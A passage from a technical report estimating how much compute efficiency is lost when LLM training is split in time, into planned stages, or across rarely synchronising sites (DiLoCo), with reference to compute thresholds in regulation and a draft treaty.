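| 405 million parameters | Split, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Split, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Split, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.35 |
| | Single run | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 10 billion parameters | Split, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Split, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Single run | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Even 1% replay removed most of the forgetting at the smaller size. At both sizes, 5% replay brought the average loss within 0.02 of the single run's. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that continual pretraining matches complete retraining.

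A loss gap of 0.02 is more significant in compute terms than it sounds. Loss falls so slowly at 600 billion tokens that halving the data would raise the 10-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.03 to 0.04, according to the two versions of the Chinchilla law. The experiment suggests a similar figure, since a model trained only on the 300 billion tokens of the Pile reached a loss of 1.75 there, against 1.72 for the single run. A gap of 0.02 is thus at least half of the improvement from the second 300 billion tokens. The formula puts the fraction at 0.6 to 0.7, but because the losses are rounded to two decimals, it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8.

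Without replay, the 10-billion-parameter model did worse on average than a single run on half the mixed data should have done, so the fraction is below 0.5. Its average of 1.99 was no better than that of the model trained without SlimPajama. A developer who cares only about the new data would be no worse off, though, because the split model did slightly better on that data.

The smaller model's gap in loss can't be converted into compute in the same way. More data had stopped helping, so almost any gap would correspond to a huge difference in compute. The model had around 1,500 tokens per parameter, and the single run on 600 billion tokens did no better on either dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone. With 50% replay, the smaller model matched the single run on average, so more replay can close the gap. The 10-billion-parameter model never had more than 5% replay, so its fraction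 may reflect the training recipe more than the splitting.

The benchmark results were mixed. The single run had a higher average than the split run with replay at 10 billion parameters (48.0 against 47.7), but a lower one at 405 million (34.3 against 35.1). The largest difference was at 10 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where the single run scored 37.8% and the split run 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect the limited training data is responsible.

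A bigger change in the data needs more replay. When the second piece was 200 billion tokens of German, the small model without replay forgot most of what it had learned from the Pile, and its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25% replay, the average loss over both languages matched the single run's. With 50%, the split run was better in both languages, even though it had seen only half of the German text. That run's fraction is nominally above 1, which suggests that the baseline was inefficient. Ibrahim and colleagues ran each configuration with only one seed.

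Developers have used these methods at much larger scale, but without a matching single run for comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V2 on a further six trillion tokens to improve its programming. Training resumed from a checkpoint taken before the final learning-rate decay and used 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its other abilities.

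### Many small pieces

Two or three large pieces are an easy case, but Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested 114 in *TiC-LM*. They sorted the web archive Common Crawl by month, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained a three-billion-parameter model on one month at a time. The earliest month supplied the first 110 billion tokens. They spread the rest of the budget, either 110 or 330 billion tokens, evenly over the other 113 months, so each month got about one or three billion.

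Such short pieces need a lower peak learning rate when training restarts. The best peak for a monthly piece was a thirtieth of the original, far lower than Gupta or Ibrahim and their colleagues had recommended. The best results on web text came from lowering the peak further each month and devoting half of each piece to replay. Without replay, the models became steadily worse at predicting the older months, and changing the schedule alone could not prevent this. But replay made the models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing programming library that did not exist when the archive began.

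A continual run of 440 billion tokens matched a series of seven separately retrained models, which used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, with 2.6 times less compute. Each new model in the series made the last one obsolete. Continual training therefore reduces the compute needed by a company that wants an up-to-date model every two years.

Only the last of the seven is relevant to the compute-equivalent fraction. It was a single run on 220 billion tokens from all the months together, and it scored 50.6 on a set of 22 standard tasks. The best continual run, with twice as many tokens, ended at 50.1. Repeated runs of one of the methods differed by about 0.3, so the two may be equally good. Either way, the fraction is no more than about 0.5. The losses on web text are consistent with this. At 440 billion tokens, the continual models' average loss was about the same as that single run's on past months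 and 0.016 higher on the current month. That average slightly understates how well the continual models did, because it includes early checkpoints that had seen much less data.

Not all of this loss comes from the number of pieces. When Li and colleagues trained the model from the first month on the other 113 months at once, it scored 49.9. Using so much of the budget on one month of old web pages apparently did lasting harm, or at least helped little.

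Learning-rate schedules designed for repeated continuation may help. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compared one such type, infinite schedules, with repeated cosine decay on several large vision and language datasets. Models trained with infinite schedules consistently did better and forgot less, including when the data changed between pieces, a case that Ibrahim and colleagues had left open.

### Whether early training leaves a lasting handicap

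Older work gives reason to doubt that a split run can match a single one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These models classified new images less accurately than models trained on the full dataset from random weights. Later work describes a more general loss of plasticity, in which networks become less able to learn new things after long training. If language models behaved this way, splitting a run would hurt the final model in a way that no schedule could fix.

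Gupta and colleagues modelled their experiment on this one and found no such effect. They continued training from three checkpoints of the same model, including two earlier ones, to test whether a less fully trained model would adapt better. The latest checkpoint was the best starting point. One likely reason for the difference is that image classifiers in such experiments see the same pictures many times and can memorize the first half, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text only once.

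The strongest evidence for a handicap comes from Liew and Kato, who carried out more than 450 runs with models of up to one billion parameters. In each, a first stage of D₁ tokens of web text came before a second stage of D₂ tokens. The second stage either switched to code or mathematics, or kept the same text but enlarged the model. The final loss followed the formula

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

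The first factor captures the benefit of more first-stage training, which lowers the loss. The drawback appears in the exponent on D₂, which weakens by the same amount with every tenfold increase in D₁, so each further token in the second stage lowers the loss by less. The effect remained with 25% replay. It also remained when the second stage started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed, so re-warming is not the only cause. Liew and Kato also found larger gradients in the second stage when the first had been longer, a sign that the model was harder to optimise.

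Taken literally, the formula predicts that a long first stage eventually does more harm than good. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover in enlarged models but found no clear evidence of it. Within the range they tested, a longer first stage either helped or made no measurable difference.

The most relevant case here, which they did not test, is one where neither the data nor the model changes. They expect the loss would then depend only on the total D₁ + D₂, as it would in one continuous run. Their measurements give this assumption some support. The curvature of the loss, another sign of difficulty, tended to change with the length of the first stage when the second stage used new data or a larger model, but showed no such relation when the data stayed the same. The handicap seems to come from changing the task late, and a developer who only wants to get around a compute limit doesn't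 need to do that.

Liew and Kato mention two related findings. Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on ordinary text could become worse at learning code, which they called ossification. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning after very long pretraining. Neither problem is clearly due to splitting, because an uninterrupted run of the same length would have it too.

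### The fraction by what the developer keeps

The estimates for splitting in time range from 1 to below 0.5.

| What passes to the next piece | Fraction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, optimiser state, and position in data and schedule | 1, less any repeated steps | Follows from how training works |
| Checkpoint from before the cooldown, one cooldown at the end | About 1 | Hägele and colleagues, up to 1 billion parameters, with a short test at 8 billion |
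| The same, with a separate cooldown after each of ten pieces | 0.7 to 0.8 | Worked example above |
| Model finished with a short cooldown, same data | About 1 | Wen, Li and colleagues, up to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Weights of a cosine-trained model, new data, 5% replay | 0.5 to 0.8 | Ibrahim and colleagues, 10 billion parameters |
| The same, without replay | Below 0.5 | Ibrahim and colleagues, 10 billion parameters |
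| A model updated monthly on 113 further months of web data, with replay | About 0.5 or less | Li and colleagues, 3 billion parameters |

A developer who trains every piece itself can choose any of the first four rows, and has no technical reason to accept a fraction below about 1. The lower rows mostly describe someone who continues another organization's published model, often without access to its training data. Even that person starts with compute that somebody else has already paid for. At 10 billion parameters, the split run with replay used about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of the EU's threshold. The low fractions are therefore considerably uncertain for larger runs, but this hardly affects exact resumption, which works the same way at any size.

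## Training in planned stages

Changing the data partway through a run can waste more than half of its compute if the model forgets what it learned earlier. Developers of leading models still change the data deliberately, because a well-timed change produces a better model. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training in several stages the standard approach. A staged run can even beat a uniform run, which keeps the same data mixture throughout. The staged run's compute-equivalent fraction is then above 1, which should not happen with a good baseline.

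### How developers stage current models

Most developers switch from general web text to a smaller set of better data in a stage often called midtraining. Near the end, they train on long documents to extend the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is an unusually well documented example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark scores after every stage. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, then on 100 billion midtraining tokens, then on 50 billion tokens to extend its context window from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. Web pages make up about a quarter of the midtraining data. Most of the rest is synthetic (written by other language models or programs) and consists of maths problems, code, questions with answers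 and worked reasoning.

Midtraining used only 1.6% of the tokens, but it raised the model's average maths score from 23.5 to 59.8, its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 62.3 to 66.9. The long-context stage then lowered the maths score to 54.4, even though two thirds of its data came from the midtraining mix.

Other developers divide their tokens very differently. The figures for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in the table come from *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) and cover only the change in context length. The last two rows come from the developers' own reports, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

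| Model | Main stage (tokens) | Later stages (tokens) | Later stages' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 126 billion, longer context | 0.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 100 billion midtraining, 50 billion longer context | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion | 800 billion, longer context | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion | 200 billion midtraining (two runs, averaged), 100 billion longer context | 5% |
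| Solar Open 2 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion stricter selection, 0.9 trillion longer context | 16% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 19.9 trillion | 9.3 trillion, better data and longer context | 32% |

Developers leave long contexts until late in training because a standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones in its context, so the compute per token grows with the length of the text. They often lengthen the context in several steps and keep replaying data from earlier stages. Half of the 1.26 trillion midtraining tokens described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) came from the pretraining mix. For the model in *ZGCM-1* (2026), replay fell from 13% to 9% of the data as the context grew to 256,000 tokens.

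Scores from before and after a stage do not show that staging beats uniform training. Ettinger and colleagues also tried a 100-billion-token midtraining mix without maths, code or reasoning data, and the model scored 27.5 in maths, compared with 57.3 with the final mix. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the content of the data. A uniform run would have included the same maths problems, spread thinly over six trillion tokens. Measuring the effect of order requires two runs on the same data in different orders.

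### Why late data counts differently

The optimiser AdamW does two things at every step. It shrinks all the weights slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds the new update. The finished model is therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is the strength of the weight decay and T is the last step. An update counts for more if the learning rate was high at that step, and for less if weight decay then shrank it many times. With a constant learning rate, the last updates count most. If the learning rate falls to zero, an update's contribution rises for much of training and then drops to zero at the end, so scarce, valuable data should help most late in training but before the final steps.

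Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) tested this idea in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They evaluated trained models on their own training batches, in the original order, to see which batches each model had retained best. The weights c_i predicted the pattern well after a correction for early updates, which become less useful as the model's parameters move away from where those updates were computed.

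They then trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which were rich in code, and put the code-rich data in a different tenth of each run. Under all three learning-rate schedules, the code-rich data helped most when placed where the model retained its data best, and this placement also beat spreading the code evenly. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The best place for the code-rich data in that schedule was before the drop, even though the loss fell fastest after it.

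The same analysis explains a well-known null result. Meta's Llama 3 team finished training on practice problems from two maths benchmarks, GSM8K, which contains school maths questions, and a harder one. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot on GSM8K, but the 405-billion-parameter model did not. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase lasted 40 million tokens at 16 million tokens per batch. That is about three updates, during which an already tiny learning rate was falling to zero.

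### Staged and uniform runs on the same data

The largest controlled comparison is Nvidia's *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024), in which Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in two phases. The first phase used diverse data, and the second used data rich in maths, code and selected web text. They trained a second model on the same sources in the same overall proportions, but in random order.

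| Benchmark | Random order | Two phases |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.49 | 56.28 |
| Reasoning tasks | 59.69 | 60.34 |
| GSM8K | 30.86 | 40.33 |
| Code | 35.55 | 38.33 |
| Average over all tasks | 51.12 | 52.86 |

The gain is almost entirely in maths and code, with none on MMLU. Choosing good proportions for the sources mattered more than the order of the data. A third model, trained on each source in proportion to its size, averaged only 45.17.

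Another experiment by Feng and colleagues allows a rough conversion of the gain from staging into compute. Training a two-phase model on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of one trillion raised its average by 1.0 point, or by 2.2 points when they adjusted the data to avoid too much repetition. If the randomly ordered model improves with data at a similar rate, it would need 1.5 to 2.5 times the compute to match the 1.7-point gain from staging. This estimate is loose because it rests on an average of noisy benchmarks and the gain is concentrated in two skills. Feng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but compared it with the shorter staged run rather than a randomly ordered run of the same length.

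Smaller experiments show that the gain can disappear under an ordinary learning-rate schedule. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted 30 billion tokens of web text from worst to best by an automatic quality score and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on them. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

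| Learning rate | Random order | Sorted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Constant, then a cooldown | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting text by quality did not help with a cooldown, because the best text arrived as the updates were becoming too small for the model to learn much from it. Averaging checkpoints reduces noise without shrinking the updates, so the model could still learn from that text. Even then, the best sorted run beat the best randomly ordered one by only 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.2 points when good data was scarce and training already had two stages, but sorting only the second stage, which contained the good data, made no difference.

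*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) partly reconciles these results. In its experiments, a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion web tokens received another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of maths. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, mixing the maths in early gave a lower maths loss than saving it for a final stage of pure maths. With a constant learning rate, the ranking reversed. The same reversal appeared in a three-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

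The best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the maths data was introduced and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 sets of runs, the best decay took up between 10% and 40% of the training time after that introduction. So a developer who changes the order of the data but not the learning-rate schedule may see no benefit or even do worse. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, adding more curated data over the last 10% of training gave the best score when it coincided with a cooldown, but with cosine decay the score was slightly lower than without the extra curated data.

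Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by changing the batch size. In their mathematical model, part of the remaining error shrinks with the number of updates and part comes from noise in recent data. The position of the good data makes no difference if noise is the bottleneck and the developer adapts the batch size to the quality of the data, but the good data belongs at the end if the number of updates is the bottleneck. They applied the idea to midtraining a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 108 billion tokens. Using smaller batches when the better data arrived and larger ones at the end raised average accuracy by 1.7 points over a constant learning rate with a cooldown. Both runs had stages, so the result is evidence about how to run a stage well but doesn't show whether having one helps.

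The evidence for other orderings is weaker. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens for *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) and found that easy-to-hard ordering can help as a warm-up before random order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls the results mixed and finds that models go through the same broad phases of learning whatever the order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* reports much larger gains, up to 12.4 points, but its experiments used deliberately small datasets, so they are weak evidence about a run on trillions of tokens.

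### Growing the model

A developer can also enlarge the model between stages, which saves compute because each token takes less while the model is small. If a model has half its final size for the first half of its tokens, the whole run uses 25% less compute than training at full size throughout. If the final loss is the same, the fraction is 1/0.75, or 1.33, relative to a run of fixed size. This is the most the plan can save, because the small model may learn less from each token.

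Growth can take three forms:

- **Adding layers.** A language model processes text through a sequence of layers. The developer trains a shallow model, inserts new layers that are either random or copies of existing ones, and continues. In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the new layers first train alone while the old ones stay fixed, and then the whole model trains on harder data.
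- **Adding width.** The developer duplicates some of the units inside each layer and halves the weights leading out of each copy. The larger model then gives the same output as before, and small random differences let the copies develop separately.
- **Adding experts.** A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel versions of one part of each layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. In "upcycling", the developer copies that part of an ordinary (dense) model into every expert and adds a new router. This adds many parameters but much less work per token.

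The evidence conflicts on whether the savings last at larger scale. The layer-adding method above improved results on knowledge-heavy tasks, but only in tests of up to one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) reports that loss falls faster with compute when models grow from one layer or none than when their size is fixed, for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. If that trend continued, the saving would grow with the size of the run, but the models were trained on OpenWebText, a public web dataset far smaller than those used to train leading models.

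Upcycling shows the opposite trend. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the dense model's training interacts with the training that follows, and that this interaction limits upcycling's efficiency at large compute budgets. Liew and Kato later measured a similar handicap in models they enlarged without adding experts. These results don't strictly contradict the one-layer experiments, since a one-layer model is a very different starting point from a fully trained dense one. Still, a saving measured at one billion parameters may not hold for a frontier model.

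When a model is grown from an earlier one, the compute-equivalent fraction has to count the compute used to train both, even though reusing the earlier model takes no additional compute. Solar Open 2, for example, started with compatible weights copied from Solar Open 1 and was then trained on about 12 trillion tokens.

### The right baseline

A developer with one large cluster can do everything described here in a single run, changing the data, lengthening the context, adjusting the batch size and adding layers without pausing. If a staged run is as good as a uniform run with 1.5 times the compute, the gain comes from staging. Pausing between stages doesn't change that gain if the checkpoint is complete.

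The fair baseline for a staged split run is therefore a single run with the same stages, data and schedule. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies this principle to a different change, an architecture that reuses its layers. Its conventional models go through midtraining with the same data, schedule and number of tokens as the models that reuse layers.

Using a uniform run as the baseline can also hide a loss from splitting. Suppose staging is worth 1.5 times the compute and a poor method of splitting wastes 30% of it. The staged split run then performs like a uniform run with 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times the compute, so splitting seems to lose nothing. Compared with a staged single run, it performs as if it had only 0.7 times the compute.

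A pause between stages lets a developer wait for better data or a better recipe, which could matter in practice. But the developer of a single run could get the same benefit by starting later or by changing the data during the run.

If a rule counts each stage as a separate run, the usual stage boundaries create only a weak loophole, because the stages are so unequal in size. MiniMax-M2's main stage has 68% of the tokens, so counting the model's two stages separately would let the developer use about 1.5 times the capped compute. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure would be only 1.03 times. To gain much more, the developer would have to split the main stage itself.

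Limits on further training have a different problem, because a short late stage can greatly change a model's abilities. Olmo 3 7B's midtraining more than doubled its maths score with about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, over twenty times that amount.

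## Splitting across sites that synchronise rarely

Splitting a run in time need not lose anything, because each piece can start from the exact state in which the previous one stopped. But sites that train at the same time each update their own copy of the model, and until the next exchange that copy lacks what the other sites' copies have learned. The loss of quality depends mainly on the number of sites. With the standard method, the compute-equivalent fraction is close to 1 for two sites and about 0.7 to 0.8 for eight. In a 2026 experiment with 64 sites and a small model, it was 0.14.

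### How DiLoCo works

The method grew out of local SGD. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) trains without the running averages that AdamW keeps. In local SGD, several workers start from the same weights, take a number of steps on their own data, average their weights and repeat from the average. DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023) adapts this to language models. Its workers use AdamW, and a second, "outer" optimiser combines their results.

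With M workers and a total batch of B tokens per step, one round goes as follows:

1. Every worker copies the shared weights θ.
2. Worker m takes H training steps alone, with batches of B/M tokens, and ends at its own weights θ_m.
3. It calculates how far it has moved: Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The workers exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M)/M.
5. The outer optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient. It first updates a running total, u ← μu + Δ, and then the shared weights, θ ← θ − η(Δ + μu).

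Here η is the outer learning rate and μ sets how slowly earlier rounds fade from the running total. If μ is 0 and η is 1, the last step sets the shared weights to the average of the workers' weights, as in local SGD. A μ above 0 adds momentum, so the shared weights keep moving in directions that were consistent across earlier rounds. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight workers and reached a loss of 2.990 without momentum and 2.950 with it, compared with 2.881 for ordinary training.

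The total FLOP is practically the same as for a single run, because the workers together process as many tokens and the outer step adds only a few operations per parameter every H steps. The sites, however, communicate H times less often. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on two half-clusters, each update took 1.6 seconds of computing and 45 seconds of waiting. With H = 30, the chips compute for 48 seconds between waits, so the run takes about twice as long as it would in one place. With H = 300, it takes less than a tenth longer.

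Charles and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth a 405-billion-parameter model would need between sites for the chips to spend at least half their time computing. Ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needs 3.6 with H = 50 and 0.7 with H = 300. Both DiLoCo figures are far below the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would count two groups of chips as one cluster on bandwidth alone.

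### Why the copies drift apart

Each worker trains on different batches, so the copies of the model differ slightly after one step. Each worker then computes its gradients at different parameter values, and the differences build up until the workers next synchronise.

Whether drift does harm depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x, and two workers have drifted to x = 1 and x = 3. If the loss is x²/2, its gradient is x. The workers' gradients are 1 and 3, and their average, 2, equals the gradient at the midpoint, so the average of the two workers moves as a single model at the midpoint would. If the loss is x⁴/4, the gradient is x³. The workers' gradients are then 1 and 27, which average 14, while the gradient at the midpoint is 8, so the average of the workers' steps is larger than the step a single model there would take.

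Woodworth, Bullins and colleagues (2020), in *Is Local SGD Better than Minibatch SGD?*, analysed local training with plain SGD on convex (bowl-shaped) problems and compared it with a simple alternative that communicates equally rarely. In the alternative, the workers stay at the shared weights for the whole round, compute H gradients each and combine them into one update with a very large batch. If this worked as well as local SGD, there would be no reason to take local steps.

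The table gives the best guarantees on the remaining error, leaving out constants. T is the number of gradients each worker computes over the whole run, and s measures the noise in one worker's gradient.

| Method | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Synchronising at every step | 1/T + s/√(MT) |
| One large-batch update per round | H/T + s/√(MT) |
| Local SGD, quadratic loss | 1/T + s/√(MT) |
| Local SGD, any convex loss | 1/T + s/√(MT) + (s²H)^(1/3)/T^(2/3) |

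For a quadratic loss like x²/2, local SGD has the same guarantee as synchronising at every step, for any H. For other convex losses, drift adds a third term. Local SGD is still better than large batches when there are many workers and more local steps per round than rounds, but Woodworth and colleagues also constructed problems on which it is worse.

Earlier theory had been less favourable. Sebastian Stich's 2018 analysis proved a bound that shrinks only as (H/T)^(2/3), more slowly than the H/T bound for large batches. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) notes that dozens of papers had tried and failed to prove that local SGD has an advantage over such simple baselines.

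The third term also implies that more workers and longer intervals should both make drift worse. In most experiments the total batch stays fixed, so with M workers each one gets a batch M times smaller and s² becomes M times larger. The middle term then stays the same, while the drift term grows with the cube root of M × H. But these are worst-case guarantees that cover neither AdamW nor the non-convex loss of a language model, so they can't predict the size of the penalty.

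Drift is more serious if the sites train on different kinds of data, because their copies of the model then move toward different solutions. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) proves that if the data differ enough, local SGD is strictly worse than large batches, however long each round lasts. A developer can avoid this by shuffling one dataset and dividing it among the sites, as the language-model experiments below do.

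Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MuLoCo*, measured the effect of drift in a real model. They trained a 416-million-parameter model in the ordinary way, then continued from the same checkpoint for 30 steps with either one worker or 2 to 16. With more workers, the direction of the averaged change matched that of the single worker's change less closely. They also broke the change in each weight matrix into independent directions and measured the strength of each. With AdamW, the strengths fell sharply when the workers' changes were averaged, which suggests that the changes partly cancelled out. Thérien and colleagues consider this the likely main cause of DiLoCo's losses but say they haven't shown a direct causal link.

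### One to eight workers

Charles and colleagues ran the first large study of how DiLoCo scales. They trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, on C4 web text, with 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30. For the seven sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and outer learning rate separately for each number of workers. The table compares DiLoCo's final loss with that of ordinary training. A negative figure means DiLoCo did better.

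| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |
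| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

With two workers, training does about as well as ordinary training in models with at least a few hundred million parameters, and slightly better in the largest models. Four and eight workers do worse at every size, but the gap narrows as models grow. Leading developers usually train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, so Charles and colleagues also tried 4 and 16 times as many tokens, with up to four workers and without retuning. The pattern stayed essentially the same.

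Single-worker DiLoCo is still the stricter and fairer baseline, because a developer with one cluster could use it. At 10 billion parameters, two workers reach the same loss as one, 2.086.

The most useful figure for a regulator is how much worse a 2.4-billion-parameter model performs when its training is split across eight workers rather than done in a single run with the same total compute. This is the largest model in the study trained with eight workers. There are four ways to estimate the figure.

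| Estimate for eight workers | Extra compute needed | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured losses, against ordinary training | 1.25× | 0.80 |
| Measured losses, against single-worker DiLoCo | 1.35× | 0.74 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5× | 0.67 |
| Joint fit by Charles and colleagues | 1.6× | 0.61 |

The values in the first two rows are calculated from the measured losses, which were 2.351 for eight workers, 2.326 for ordinary training and 2.317 for one worker. The calculation uses the scaling laws that Charles and colleagues fitted to the baseline runs without a loss floor. With the original Chinchilla floor, the two values become 1.28 and 1.41.

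The last row comes from a single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all the DiLoCo runs up to 2.4 billion parameters:

L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

As before, the exponent in compute is half the exponent in N, here 0.0493. To reach the same loss as one worker, M workers therefore need M^(0.0116/0.0493), or about M^0.236, times as much compute. For eight workers, that is 1.6 times as much.

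The joint formula gives a larger penalty because it assumes that a given number of workers raises the loss by the same percentage at every model size, which is 2.4% for eight workers. The measured gap to the single-worker runs was 4.0% at 35 million parameters but 1.5% at 2.4 billion, so the formula overstates the penalty for the larger model. Epoch AI derived its factor of 1.5 from the same study, so that factor isn't independent evidence. The measured losses are the better guide for this model, and they imply the fraction is 0.7 to 0.8.

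Independent runs agree well with these figures. Horoi and colleagues used a different dataset and a 512-million-parameter model, and their results imply a fraction of 0.67 for eight workers against one. The same calculation for Charles and colleagues' 550-million-parameter model gives 0.66.

### Do large models escape the penalty?

If the gap keeps narrowing as models grow, it might disappear at the size of today's leading models. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate scaling law for each number of workers. In these fits, training with four workers matches ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters, and training with eight workers matches it at about 10 billion. Above those sizes, the split runs should do better.

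The two largest models test this prediction, which fails for four workers. They should have been level at 4 billion parameters and 0.4% ahead at 10 billion, but they were behind by 0.27% and 0.29%. The gap was almost the same at 2.4 billion parameters (0.26%), so it seems to have stopped narrowing.

It may not have stopped, because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for these two models from smaller ones instead of tuning each model individually. With a single worker at 10 billion parameters, one prediction method gave a loss of 2.086 and another gave 2.103. This 0.8% difference is almost three times the gap that remained with four workers. Better settings could therefore have closed that gap, but they could equally have improved the baseline.

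A gap of 0.29% is small. At 10 billion parameters, the fraction for four workers is about 0.9 to 0.95 against ordinary training and 0.85 to 0.9 against a single worker with the outer optimiser, depending on the scaling law's floor.

Thérien and colleagues ran a comparable study at five sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, with up to 16 workers and thorough tuning at every size. They too found that the penalty grows with the number of workers, but it shrank steadily with model size only when they used 16 workers. They don't know why their results differ from those of Charles and colleagues, but suggest that possible causes include differences in tuning, data and the learning-rate schedule.

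A narrowing gap in loss also overstates how much the compute penalty shrinks, because removing 1% of the loss takes more compute in a large model than in a small one if the scaling law has a floor. With the original Chinchilla values, the compute penalty for eight workers in Charles and colleagues' runs falls from a factor of 1.6 at 35 million parameters to 1.3 at 2.4 billion, while the percentage gap in loss falls by more than two-thirds.

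In the fits by Thérien and colleagues, the percentage gap in loss between 16-worker DiLoCo and ordinary training shrinks as models grow. But with a loss floor of 1.711 for all methods, loss above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.191 for 16-worker DiLoCo and −0.195 for ordinary training. The fraction of DiLoCo's compute that ordinary training would need to reach the same loss would then fall by about 9% for every hundredfold increase in compute. With a lower floor, the fraction could rise instead. It is therefore reasonable to expect a smaller percentage gap in loss for larger models, but a regulator shouldn't assume that the fraction climbs to 1.

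The largest split run in either study trained a model with 15 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues used 16 workers and MuLoCo, a version of DiLoCo in which the workers use the newer optimiser Muon instead of AdamW. The run nearly matched a single MuLoCo worker and equalled ordinary AdamW training on benchmarks. This is encouraging for splitting runs, but the result comes from one model, with settings extrapolated from smaller ones. The run used about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the EU's threshold.

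### Beyond eight workers

Some proposals to pool computing power involve thousands of sites. Epoch AI extended its estimate to 10,000 by assuming that each eightfold increase in workers multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, which gives a factor of about 6 (1.5^4.4). The joint fit gives a factor of 8.8 (10,000^0.236).

Epoch AI calls its extrapolation naive, with good reason. Both figures extend results for one to eight workers by a factor of more than a thousand, and they also depend on the assumption that the penalty follows a power law in the number of workers. Charles and colleagues tested four formulas by hiding the results for their 2.4-billion-parameter model and predicting them from the smaller ones. The power law came last. The best formula was

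L = A × N^(α + βM) + C

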